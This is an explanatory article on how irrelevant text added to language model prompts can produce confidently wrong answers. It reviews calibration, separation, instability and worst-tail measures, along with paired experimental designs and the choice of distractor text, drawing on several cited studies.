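# Measuring confidently wrong answers caused by added irrelevant context

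## What is measured: wrong answers, confidence and irrelevant text

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, base their answers on everything in the prompt. Besides the question, a prompt usually contains other text, such as search results, earlier turns of the conversation and the contents of files. Much of this text is irrelevant to the question, and researchers have known since at least 2017 that irrelevant text can turn right answers into wrong ones. Its effect on the model's confidence is a separate question. If confidence drops when the answer gets worse, the user has some warning, but not if confidence stays the same or rises.

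In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-5.4 which team came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League. Given the question alone, the model correctly answered Liverpool. When the question followed about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of random made-up words, it answered Napoli and moved Liverpool down to third. The researchers did not record the model's confidence. As a hypothetical example, suppose it reported 95% confidence in each answer. A user who saw only "Napoli, 95%" would have no particular reason to check.

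The model gets the question alone in the *clean condition* and the same question with the extra text in the *distractor condition*. The answer Napoli is an *induced error*, a wrong answer in the distractor condition to a question the model answered correctly in the clean condition. A single induced error could be due to chance, since a model often answers the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked each question 20 times per condition and drew examples like this one from questions whose accuracy changed by more than 20 percentage points.

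### Irrelevant, misleading and missing

*Irrelevant context* is text that is added to a prompt and contains no evidence for or against any answer to the question. It differs from misleading text, which contains evidence for a wrong answer, and from missing evidence, where the prompt lacks a document needed to answer the question.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a good example of misleading context in *NOVA*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for the home planet of Maggie's father in *The Simpsons*. One passage in the prompt gave the right answer, Rigel VII, and two others named different planets. The model chose one of the wrong planets and reported 80% confidence. That is a bad result, but a passage in the prompt did support the model's answer, whereas the made-up words gave no support for Napoli.

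*I Don't Know* (2026) tested the effect of missing evidence on retrieval-augmented systems, which search a collection of documents and put the passages they find into the prompt. When given only irrelevant passages, the systems running on a GPT model declined to answer in 114 of 120 runs, and those running on a Mistral model declined in all 120. Declining is sensible when the answer was supposed to come from the passages. It would be strange for the football question, because the model could answer it from memory and the made-up words removed nothing from it.

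Irrelevant context provides an unusually clear standard for judging a model, because adding it should change neither the answer nor the confidence. Liu and colleagues state this as a rule called "noise invariance", under which adding irrelevant passages should leave the model's output roughly unchanged.

Researchers define "irrelevant" differently, so two studies of irrelevant text may have tested quite different things. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and added a sentence to the passage about a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The sentence is irrelevant by the definition above because it contains no evidence about the Super Bowl, even though Jia and Liang designed it to look like an answer. Liu and colleagues reserve "irrelevant" for passages with no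 overlap in meaning with the question, and would classify the Jeff Dean sentence as on topic but insufficient.

### What people do with a confidence score

*Confidence* is a number from 0 to 1, taken as the model's probability that its answer is correct. Some systems prompt the model to state the number. Others compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or from how often repeated answers agree.

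People mostly use the confidence score as a cut-off. The standard rule, set out in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023), is to give the answer if its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstain. An operator can also send low-scoring answers to a person instead of withholding them.

Such rules help, within limits. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) tested them on a mixture of familiar questions and questions unlike the model's training data, and measured how many a system could answer while getting 80% of its answers right. The system could answer 48.2% of the questions with a rule based on the model's own top probability, and 56.1% with a rule based on a second program trained to predict the model's errors. The first rule abstained too rarely on the unfamiliar questions. A prompt that starts with thousands of tokens of gibberish is also unfamiliar,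 so the same thing may happen there.

With a threshold of 0.9, the rule would have stopped the answer to the football question if the model had given Napoli a confidence of 0.60, and a person could have looked up the group table. At 0.95, the answer passes. Raising the threshold to 0.96 would stop it, but would also stop every correct answer with a confidence of 0.95. The rule cannot catch a *high-confidence error*, which is a wrong answer whose confidence is at or above a stated threshold, such as 0.9.

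Confidently wrong answers are fairly common. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, Julka (2026) sampled five answers per question from two kinds of retrieval system and measured how far they agreed, which many methods treat as confidence. All five answers agreed in 42% of the errors from one kind of system and 59% from the other. No threshold on agreement can separate those errors from unanimous correct answers. The cause was faulty retrieval, with all five samples relying on the same bad search result. Irrelevant text could plausibly have a similar effect, since every sample reads the same padded prompt. Accepting an answer only when separate checks on the answer, the evidence and the retrieval all rated it low-risk meant rejecting some answers, but 91.9% of those accepted were correct, compared with 69.7% when the system accepted everything.

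### Two things a confidence score can get right

A confidence score can be good in two ways, and it can have one without the other. *Calibration* means that confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, so about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. *Separation* means that correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Here are four invented answers, two right and two wrong, each with two different confidence scores.

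| Answer | Correct? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 2 | yes | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 3 | no | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 4 | no | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Score A gives all four answers 0.50, and half of them are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it is useless for deciding which answers to release, because any threshold lets through all four or none.

Score B has the opposite problem. Both correct answers rank above both wrong ones, so a threshold of 0.95 would separate them. But the scores average 0.95 when only half the answers are right, and an operator who read them as probabilities of being correct and set the threshold at 0.9 would release both wrong answers.

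An operator can fix score B by moving the threshold or rescaling the numbers, provided someone has noticed how far off they are. Neither change can fix score A, because it lacks the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. Irrelevant text can undo the fix to score B, because operators typically choose a threshold on one set of prompts and then keep it. If added text later raises all the scores by a similar amount, the ranking still holds, but the old threshold starts letting errors through.

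The distinction is established, though the names vary. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) credits Xiong and colleagues with evaluating the two separately, as probability calibration and failure prediction, and with finding that the confidence models state in words is often too high. A score can fail on both counts. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) plotted stated confidence for six combinations of model and question set, and found high scores that did little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. It also offers a partial explanation, which is that the internal components that produce the stated number respond to which answer the model has committed to and are largely insensitive to whether that answer is true. If that holds more widely, there is no reason to expect confidence to fall just because irrelevant text has changed the model's answer.

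### From accuracy to confidence

Early studies of distraction did not measure confidence. Jia and Liang tested sixteen reading-comprehension models and reported F1, a measure of word overlap between the model's answer and the right one. Average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4% when they added sentences like the one about Jeff Dean. Six years later, in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added single irrelevant sentences to grade-school arithmetic problems and reported accuracy.

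Both teams had data they could have used to measure confidence. In one experiment, Jia and Liang used the model's probabilities over possible answers to search for the most damaging words to insert. Shi and colleagues sampled up to 20 solutions to a problem and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy; the size of the majority would have served as a confidence score. Neither team was studying confidence, so their results don't show how sure the models were when they answered wrongly.

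Accuracy is still the usual measure. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, remark that most work on how prompts present information relies on it, and they score their own benchmark of paired prompts the same way. One of their side results does bear on confidence. They checked whether entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, could tell prompts with many distractors from prompts with few. It scored 0.492 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Accuracy generally fell as the distractors multiplied, in other words, while the model's word-by-word uncertainty gave next to no sign of it. (The test ranked prompts from many different problems together, so it could have missed a small shift within each problem.)

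Research on confidence under altered passages developed in parallel, mostly from interest in when a system should abstain. *Knowing More About Questions Can Help* (2021) tested error predictors on reading passages that an adversary had manipulated. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) compared a model's confidence on the same example before and after the passages were altered. That is the right comparison, but the altered passages contained conflicting evidence, so the study concerns misleading text rather than irrelevant text.

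Tests with irrelevant passages came later still. *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) added entirely unrelated documents to medical questions and found worse calibration in two model families, Phi and Qwen. Such text doesn't always lower accuracy, and one Llama model became more accurate with unrelated documents in the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that average stated confidence rose when they put two irrelevant passages next to the one that held the answer.

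The clearest evidence that irrelevant text can raise confidence by itself comes from Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*. They took reasoning that the open model Qwen3-32B had written for maths problems without irrelevant text in the prompt, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model rate its confidence in what remained. The model gave its highest rating to 62.0% of these pieces of reasoning, and to 90.4% of the same pieces when the prompt began with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Because the figures combine right and wrong solutions, they show that confidence rose but not how much of the rise was in wrong solutions.

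### The steps of a measurement

Measuring whether irrelevant text causes confidently wrong answers takes four steps. The first is to prepare each question in a clean condition and a distractor condition that differ only in the irrelevant text. The second is to measure the model's confidence in each answer, using the same method in both conditions. The third is to compute three changes between the conditions: in the rate of high-confidence errors, in calibration (usually measured by expected calibration error, or ECE) and in separation (measured by AUROC). The fourth is to test whether each change is larger than chance would produce. Because a model's answers vary between runs, even two runs of the clean condition will differ. The size of that difference is the *noise floor*, and a change no larger than this is not evidence that the irrelevant text had an effect.

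## Why a drop in accuracy does not show what happened to confidence

The change in accuracy between the two conditions can hide harm in two ways. Accuracy can stay level while many answers change, because questions the model newly gets right offset those it newly gets wrong. Accuracy also counts every wrong answer the same, whether the model was 40% or 95% confident in it.

### Gains and losses that cancel

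Suppose a model answers ten questions many times each, with and without irrelevant text. If the text lowers its success rate on one question from 100% to 40%, raises it on another from 30% to 90%, and leaves the other eight unchanged, overall accuracy stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern in eight models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral. They generated ten contexts, each containing 10,000 tokens of random made-up words, and put them in front of questions from four benchmarks (standard test sets). MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, Humanity's Last Exam has very hard expert questions, and SimpleQA Verified has short factual ones. They used 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 500 from each of the others, and ran each question 20 times per condition, which gives it a success rate in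 each condition rather than a single right or wrong result.

Write $s_{i0}$ for the success rate on question $i$ in the clean condition, $s_{ic}$ for the rate in the distractor condition, and $\Delta_i = s_{ic} - s_{i0}$ for the change. The change in accuracy is the plain average of the $\Delta_i$, so pluses and minuses cancel. *Instability* averages the size of the changes and ignores their direction:

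$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

*Worst-tail degradation* is the average fall among the tenth of the questions that fell the most:

$$\text{WTD} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in W} \Delta_i$$

Here $W$ is the set of the $m$ questions with the lowest $\Delta_i$, and $m$ is a tenth of $N$, rounded up. In the ten-question example, the change in accuracy is zero, instability is 12 percentage points and worst-tail degradation is 60 points.

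Here are some of the results, in percentage points. Zhang and colleagues subtracted from both new measures the amount that chance alone would produce.

| Model and benchmark | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| gpt-4.1, GPQA-Diamond | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA-Diamond | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

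The clearest case is the second row, where gibberish had no apparent effect on gpt-4.1's overall accuracy but lowered its success rate by about 20 points on the 50 questions it handled worst. Mistral-Large-3 lost three points overall and more than 50 points on its worst 19 questions.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives a handy way to read these figures. Instability is the average gain plus the average loss, and the change in accuracy is the average gain minus the average loss, with both averages taken over all the questions. Before the subtraction for chance, gpt-5.4's instability on MMLU-Pro was 6.7 points. Its average gain was therefore 2.3 points and its average loss 4.4, and the reported drop of 2.1 is what remained after one offset the other. A few questions account for most of the loss. The worst tenth fell by 36.8 points before the subtraction, which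 contributes 3.7 of the 4.4 points. (Chance inflates all of these uncorrected figures somewhat.)

Adding gibberish before a question can make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, and one change of each kind leaves accuracy the same. gpt-5.4 normally got 22 / 2 + 9 right, but with the gibberish it worked out that 22 / 2 is 11 and then wrongly added 9 to get 19. Another question asked for the vowel without a vertical axis of symmetry. The model chose Z, which is not a vowel, when it saw the question alone, but correctly chose E with the gibberish.

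Reynolds also summarised all 32 combinations of model and benchmark in Zhang and colleagues' data. The median absolute change in accuracy was 0.68 points, and the median instability was 6.78. This tenfold difference somewhat overstates the contrast, because Reynolds's instability figure still includes chance variation. The 32 results are also not independent, because the same questions and related models recur across them.

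Other kinds of change to a model or its prompt produce the same cancellation. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined public test results for models that developers had shrunk to make them cheaper to run. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the shrunken model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those 145, some answers had switched between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 questions, 17.17% of answers went from right to wrong and the same share went from wrong to right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reworded questions without changing their meaning and found mismatches on up to 23.12% of the questions even where accuracy was identical.

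*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that read images on yes/no questions about pictures, with and without an unrelated passage drawn from Wikipedia text. On one benchmark, the passage raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, by 0.1 points but flipped 9.0% of its answers. Every flip on a yes/no question either creates an error or removes one, so about 4.5% of the answers became wrong and about 4.5% became correct. The share of "yes" answers also fell by 7.9 points, which the change in accuracy does not show.

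### Which questions change

Zhang and colleagues found almost no overlap between models in the questions that irrelevant text damaged. The correlation between one model's per-question changes and another's was close to zero, so a developer cannot rely on a single list of vulnerable questions for every model.

Noise could produce that result, so they checked whether each model's own changes were repeatable. They randomly split each model's trials into two halves, computed the change on every question in each half, and correlated the two sets of changes. The average correlation was 0.73 on MMLU-Pro and 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it was the lowest of the four benchmarks. Each model therefore has its own fairly stable set of vulnerable questions, and a list of them made with one model is of little use for another.

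Even for a single model, which questions are affected depends on the irrelevant text. Ten tokens of made-up words were enough to cause measurable instability. More text generally made it worse, though gpt-5.5's worst-tail degradation levelled off after 100 tokens while gpt-5.4's kept growing up to 10,000. The affected questions also changed with the amount of text. For gpt-5.4, the per-question changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000.

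A model that passes a test with one kind of irrelevant text may well fail with another. Zhang and colleagues also tried random real tokens, random web pages, and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions. The conversation caused the most instability on both benchmarks used for this comparison, possibly because it most resembles the task. The made-up words caused the worst tail on MMLU-Pro and the mildest on SimpleQA Verified. The changes from different kinds of text correlated at 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA Verified, so the affected questions overlapped only in part.

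A developer who looks only at accuracy can also misjudge whether a remedy works. When Zhang and colleagues told gpt-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3, and its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4, but the change in accuracy was 0.0 with and without the instruction. Letting gpt-5.4 reason before answering helped similarly, although most of the benefit came from a small amount of reasoning. Raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce its worst-tail degradation further.

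The opposite mistake is possible as well. Developers train a raw model further to make it follow instructions, a stage called post-training. Google's open model gemma-4-12B lost 0.5 points of accuracy to irrelevant text before post-training and only 0.1 points after it, which looks like progress. Its worst-tail degradation meanwhile rose from 24.5 to 40.7. Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 13.7 to 21.3. (These tests used 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text and made no subtraction for chance, so the levels are not comparable with those in the table.)

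Accuracy tended to change somewhat more on questions the model already answered inconsistently in clean trials. Zhang and colleagues measured this inconsistency as $s_{i0}(1 - s_{i0})$, which is highest when half the clean trials are right and zero when all or none are. They used separate trials to calculate the inconsistency and the change, because noise in shared clean trials would create a false link between the two. The correlation between inconsistency and the squared size of the change was 0.21. With so few trials per question, even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.43, so the link is real but modest. Inconsistency was of almost no use in predicting the direction of the change, since questions with inconsistent answers were about as likely to improve as to get worse.

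None of this shows how sure the models were of their changed answers, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure that. For the models they ran themselves, they recorded the probability on the correct option, but a drop in that probability doesn't show how confident the model was in a wrong answer. Suppose it falls from 0.90 to 0.10 on a four-option question. The remaining 0.90 could all be on one wrong option, which would be a high-confidence error, or it could be split evenly among the three wrong options at 0.30 each, in which case the model is mostly guessing.

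### The same drop with opposite confidence

Irrelevant text can harm users who rely on confidence even when it corrects as many answers as it makes wrong. Users who accept every answer receive, as a group, the same number of wrong answers as before. But suppose the text turns a right answer at 0.95 confidence into a wrong answer at 0.95, and a wrong answer at 0.40 into a right answer at 0.40. Accuracy has not changed, but a user who accepts only answers at 0.95 used to get one right answer from this pair and now gets one wrong answer. The corrected answer doesn't help this user, who was going to look up that question anyway.

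The following invented data set of 1,000 questions shows the problem on a larger scale. Two models, A and B, answer every question in both conditions, and each answer comes with a confidence of 0.95, 0.70 or 0.40. The two models have identical results in the clean condition. Each cell gives the number of correct answers, then the number of wrong ones.

| Confidence | Clean, A and B | Distractor, A | Distractor, B |
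|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 570 / 30 | 456 / 24 | 550 / 100 |
| 0.70 | 210 / 90 | 224 / 96 | 170 / 100 |
| 0.40 | 40 / 60 | 80 / 120 | 40 / 40 |
| Total | 820 / 180 | 760 / 240 | 760 / 240 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 76% | 76% |

Irrelevant text lowers both models' accuracy by six points, but the number of wrong answers given at 0.95 confidence falls from 30 to 24 in model A and rises from 30 to 100 in model B. If a study reported only accuracy, the two models would appear equally robust.

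A user might accept every answer given at 0.95 confidence and look up the rest. In the clean condition, this user accepts 600 answers, of which 30 are wrong, and looks up 400. With irrelevant text in the prompt, the user accepts 480 of model A's answers, of which 24 are wrong, and looks up 520. One in twenty accepted answers is wrong in both conditions, so the harm is the extra work of looking up 120 more questions.

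With model B, the user accepts 650 answers, and 100 of them are wrong. The error rate among accepted answers has risen from 5% to about 15%. The user also has fewer questions to look up, 350 instead of 400. Without an answer key, this user would probably think the system had improved, while the user of model A would notice it getting worse. An operator who tracks only how many answers pass the threshold would get a warning about model A instead of model B. Raising the threshold wouldn't help with model B, because 0.95 is already the highest confidence it gives.

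In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) study AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. They argue that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random just as often, so they also score calibration and separation. Their robustness scores, however, divide accuracy under altered conditions by normal accuracy. For the invented data, this gives both models 76/82, or 0.93. To tell A from B, one would have to combine the paper's robustness and confidence scores by measuring confidence in both conditions.

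The table also does not track individual questions. Each model has 60 more wrong answers in the distractor condition than in the clean one, so each has at least 60 induced errors and could have many more. The totals would be the same if all 240 wrong answers were induced errors and the model now got right the 180 questions it originally got wrong.

Some of model B's 70 additional errors at 0.95 could also be old mistakes that now have higher confidence, rather than induced errors. If, in a variation on the invented data, irrelevant text changed no answers but raised the confidence of 70 of the 90 wrong answers at 0.70 to 0.95, accuracy would stay at 82%, and instability and worst-tail degradation would both be zero. The user who accepts answers at 0.95 would still receive 100 wrong ones instead of 30. Zhang and colleagues' measures therefore fix the cancellation problem with accuracy, but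 they still miss changes in confidence. A model could score perfectly on them even though its high-confidence answers had become much more dangerous to trust.

### Signs of both patterns in real models

Each pattern has some support from tests of real models. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern like model A's. Entropy rose steadily as up to ten distractors were added before each question, which means the models became less confident. But this test used only distractors that a language model had written to resemble the question, so unrelated text may have a different effect. The entropy figures also average over right and wrong answers.

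*Caliper* (2026) tested five models on original and altered questions about cause and effect, and compared confidence on the questions they newly got wrong with confidence on those they still got right. On one class of questions, every model's confidence fell two to five times as much on the new errors. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average fall was 0.135 on new errors and 0.025 on answers that stayed correct. A fall of 0.135 would lower an answer's confidence from 0.95 to 0.815, so if the same pattern held for irrelevant text, a confidence threshold would catch many induced errors. The alteration was not irrelevant text, though, so this result is only a reason for hope.

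Wang and colleagues' image questions provide more direct evidence, and it is mixed. For each question they computed a margin, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no". A positive margin means the model answers yes, and a margin far from zero means it is sure. The margin with irrelevant text, $m_c$, turned out to follow roughly a straight line in the margin without it, $m_0$. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about whether an object appears in a picture, the line was

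$$m_c \approx 0.55\,m_0 - 1.05$$

The factor 0.55 pulls every margin towards zero, and the −1.05 pushes every answer towards "no".

A correct "yes" with a margin of 1 has a confidence of 0.73. The line moves that margin to −0.5, which is a "no" with a confidence of 0.62, so the induced error is not a confident one. On this line, an answer flips only if its clean margin is between 0 and about 1.9, and no flipped answer can have a confidence above 0.74. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that flips were most common where the clean margin was small. Their finding links initial doubt to changed answers more closely than Zhang and colleagues' results on text questions did. So far the pattern looks like model A.

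A wrong "no" with a margin of −1 also has a confidence of 0.73. The line moves the margin to −1.6, which raises the confidence to 0.83. The answer is still wrong, but with higher confidence, as in the variation on model B. So the same shift can produce new errors with low confidence and raise the confidence of existing errors. Individual answers scatter around the line, so some new errors will have higher confidence than it predicts.

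The best support for model B's pattern comes from Rodionov and colleagues. Their comparison of identical reasoning isolates the effect of the prompt on confidence, but in practice irrelevant text also changes the reasoning, usually making it shorter. They also report the two effects combined. Qwen3-32B gave its top confidence rating to 62.0% of the solutions it wrote and rated without irrelevant text, and to 85.4% of those it wrote and rated with it. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead of a verbal category, the share with the top score rose less, from 85.9% to 90.2%.

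The rise in confidence appeared when the researchers asked for ratings of nearly finished solutions, but not when they asked earlier. When they kept only the first half of the reasoning, the model gave its top rating to 38.0% of solutions in the clean condition and 36.8% with irrelevant text, so the rise disappeared. The irrelevant text still raised confidence in any given half-solution, but half-solutions written with that text present received lower ratings to begin with, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

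In the same study, Rodionov and colleagues measured accuracy on other models and harder questions, with 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare as the irrelevant text. Accuracy mostly fell. On GPQA-Diamond, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b dropped from 78.3% to 57.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview stayed at 89.6%. These scores don't measure how confident either model was. Gemini's unchanged score could mean that the added text had no effect, that gains and losses cancelled out, or that the model made the same errors more confidently.

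## Building pairs of questions with and without irrelevant text

In a *paired design*, the model answers each question both with and without irrelevant text, and the experimenter compares the answers. If the two conditions used different questions, part of any difference in the results could come from one set being harder than the other.

Pairing also gives more precise results. In the invented data set, model A's accuracy falls from 82% to 76%. With 1,000 different questions in each condition, the standard error of that fall (roughly, how far chance typically moves it) is about 1.8 points. If the same 1,000 questions appear in both conditions, and 100 answers become wrong while 40 become right, the standard error is about 1.2 points. Two separate sets would need about 2,400 questions each to match that precision.

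Making the two prompts in a pair differ only in the irrelevant text is difficult, because adding text also lengthens the prompt, changes the position of the other content, and can change what the instructions mean.

### Which questions to ask

The simplest choice is to ask every question in the set. Some designs count only those the model answers correctly without the added text, since only a correct answer can turn into an induced error. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, do this for misleading text. Their main measure is the share of these correct answers that become wrong when the prompt includes a plausible hint towards a wrong answer, so questions the model already gets wrong don't lower it.

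Keeping only the questions a model answers correctly without irrelevant text works badly for measuring confidence. The rate of high-confidence errors starts at zero and can only rise, and the separation between right and wrong answers is undefined in the clean condition because there are no wrong answers. The selection also discards questions that the model already got wrong but answers wrongly with more confidence when the text is added. It is better to ask every question, compute the confidence measures on the full set, and report induced errors separately for the questions the model got right when clean.

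Regression to the mean can make even that separate figure misleading. Suppose that, of the 1,000 invented questions, a model always gets 740 right, gets 160 right half the time, and always gets 100 wrong. One run without irrelevant text produces about 820 right answers, of which about 80 were lucky. If the experimenter asks those 820 questions again, still without irrelevant text, the model will get about 40 wrong. If the second run had included irrelevant text, those 40 errors would have looked as if the text had caused them. Accuracy on the full set stays at 82%, because the model now gets right about 40 of the 180 questions it missed the first time.

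The remedy is to pick the questions with one clean run and take the answers for comparison from a second. The baseline for the distractor condition is then 780 right answers out of 820, instead of a perfect score. Confidence comparisons also need a second clean run. If an experimenter picks questions because the model was at least 90% confident in one run, its confidence will probably be a little lower in the next, and this could hide a rise caused by the irrelevant text.

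A stricter requirement for including questions helps only partly. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time still has a 12% chance of passing a test that requires 20 right answers out of 20. A stricter requirement also changes what the experiment measures. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on altered French questions and found that answers mostly went from right to wrong where the model had barely preferred the right option. Dropping all the questions where the model's preference is weak therefore removes most of the answers that could have changed, and makes the model look more robust than it is.

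To build GSM-IC, a set of arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences, Shi and colleagues sampled 1,000 grade-school problems and kept 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. This leaves many correct answers that irrelevant text could turn wrong, but it makes the base set easy. One model scored 95% on the problems without irrelevant sentences when the prompt included worked reasoning.

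### Which text to add

Made-up words are the safest choice because they contain almost no information. Zhang and colleagues generated random strings of three to eight letters, discarded those that appear too often in English, and kept a vocabulary of 10,000. They drew words from it at random and put the result in a separate message before the question. They ran each question twice with each of their ten texts, so that no single odd text could determine the result.

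Pages of gibberish are unrealistic because hardly anyone sends them to a model. Random web pages look more like what a search tool returns, though a page may touch on the question by accident. Unrelated chat history resembles ordinary use of an assistant, but Zhang and colleagues took theirs from the benchmark itself, so it also showed the model a series of answers in the format it was about to use. Lee and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by taking conversations from WildChat, a collection of real user chats.

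Irrelevant passages can be off topic, or on the same topic as the question without containing the answer. Search tools return the second kind when they narrowly fail, and it tends to do more harm. *MUDDLE* (2026) compared the two at equal length. Same-topic documents lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5-mini more than random ones, which left it close to its score without distractors. The effect was small and varied between models. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) asked models to find one record among 300, always in about 20,000 tokens, and changed only how the other records looked. Every model lost the most accuracy when the wrong records had the same format as the right one.

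GSM-IC shows how to vary such features one at a time. Shi and colleagues wrote sentence templates with blanks for a name and a number. In a problem about Jeanne buying tickets for fairground rides, the added sentence might be "Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day", or the shoe size of someone called Ada. The name can overlap with the problem or not, and the number can be similar in size to the others or far outside their range. The combinations gave 58,052 examples from the 100 problems. Overlap in wording with the original problem mattered, but the size of the number made little difference.

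A sensible experiment adds at least two kinds of text, one that plainly carries no information and one that resembles the text the system will be given in use. If only the second kind makes answers worse, the experimenter has more reason to check whether it was really irrelevant.

### Checking that the text neither helps nor contradicts

Shi and colleagues checked by hand that their added sentences left the solution unchanged, but such a sentence might still make a careful reader doubt the right answer. In one of their examples, Jessica is six years older than Claire, and Claire will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The irrelevant sentence says that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. If Jessica is 24, the father was 12 at the time and 14 when Claire was born.

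The easiest way to check that added text is irrelevant is to search it for the answer. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) excluded every distractor passage that contained the correct answer as a string. This search misses paraphrases and hints, and it is useless when the answer is "yes" or "B". It also doesn't detect text that supports a wrong answer.

Human reviewers can catch more problems. Sun and colleagues wrote four versions of each of their 1,000 questions: clean, misleading, correct (with a hint towards the right answer) and irrelevant. The irrelevant text had to match the misleading text in approximate length and apparent source, such as a forum reply or a search result. It could not mention the right answer, the planned wrong answer, or any number, name or option letter that might decide the question. A second annotator then checked every item, and an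 adjudicator settled disagreements. The ban on mentioning the wrong answer is worth copying because earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues found that models gave extra probability to words already in the prompt, whether or not they were relevant.

Larger sets usually need a language model to do the checking. NoisyBench, by Lee and colleagues, draws on eleven data sets and presents each question in four conditions: with no distractor, random documents, random chat history, or "hard negatives", which resemble the question but should not help answer it. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the hard negatives for the data sets that lacked them. One filter discarded texts that altered the question, and a second discarded those that contained or implied the correct answer. The two filters removed 2.7% of the items, leaving the same 2,766 questions in every condition. A separate check of the random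 documents and chats found no leaked answers.

Both filters mainly guard against text that changes or gives away the right answer. Lee and colleagues describe the hard negatives for GPQA-Diamond's science questions as "conflicting", so some may be misleading rather than irrelevant. The random documents and chats are therefore safer conditions for studying confident errors caused by irrelevant text.

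In arithmetic problems, an experimenter can guarantee that added text is irrelevant by controlling which quantities the answer depends on. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the GSM-DC benchmark this way in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* Their program generates a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow means that one quantity depends on another. It finds the chain of steps that leads to the answer, then adds distractor quantities that no part of the solution depends on, though they may themselves depend on quantities in the solution. The program then turns the graph into sentences and shuffles them.

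In one problem, a campus has 3 supermarkets of one kind, a science park has one more market than that, and the campus has four times as many meat markets as the science park has markets. The task is to find the number of meat markets. The number of seafood shops, which is a sum of the other quantities, is irrelevant because no step towards the answer uses it.

This method gives exact control over the number of distractors. On problems with five reasoning steps, xAI's Grok-3-Beta got every step right in 43% of solutions with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 problems for each setting. A stricter paired version would use the same 100 graphs in every setting, include a setting with no distractors, and control for the extra length.

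One could also use the results to check whether the added text is neutral. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) collected 30 answers to each statistics question with added text and 30 without, and found that the differences in the number correct centred near zero for all 26 models. This is some evidence against systematic hints, but only weak evidence that each text is neutral, because helpful and harmful texts cancel out in the average. Irrelevant text can also fail this check, because if it distracts a model, the differences will shift below zero, just as they would if the text contradicted the answer. Checking for neutrality therefore still requires reading the texts.

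### What to compare with

The obvious baseline is the question without any added text. Comparing it with the padded prompt shows whether padding makes confidently wrong answers more likely, but it doesn't separate the effect of the added text's content from the effects of its length and of having any text before the question.

Sun and colleagues' four versions show how one condition can serve as a control for another. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 96.0% right on clean questions, 96.1% with irrelevant text and 86.1% with misleading text. The irrelevant and misleading texts were similar in length and style, so those features cannot explain the ten-point drop in accuracy from one to the other. The irrelevant text has no such control. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, fell from 60.5% to 53.9% when irrelevant text was added, and the cause could have been the content or just the longer prompt.

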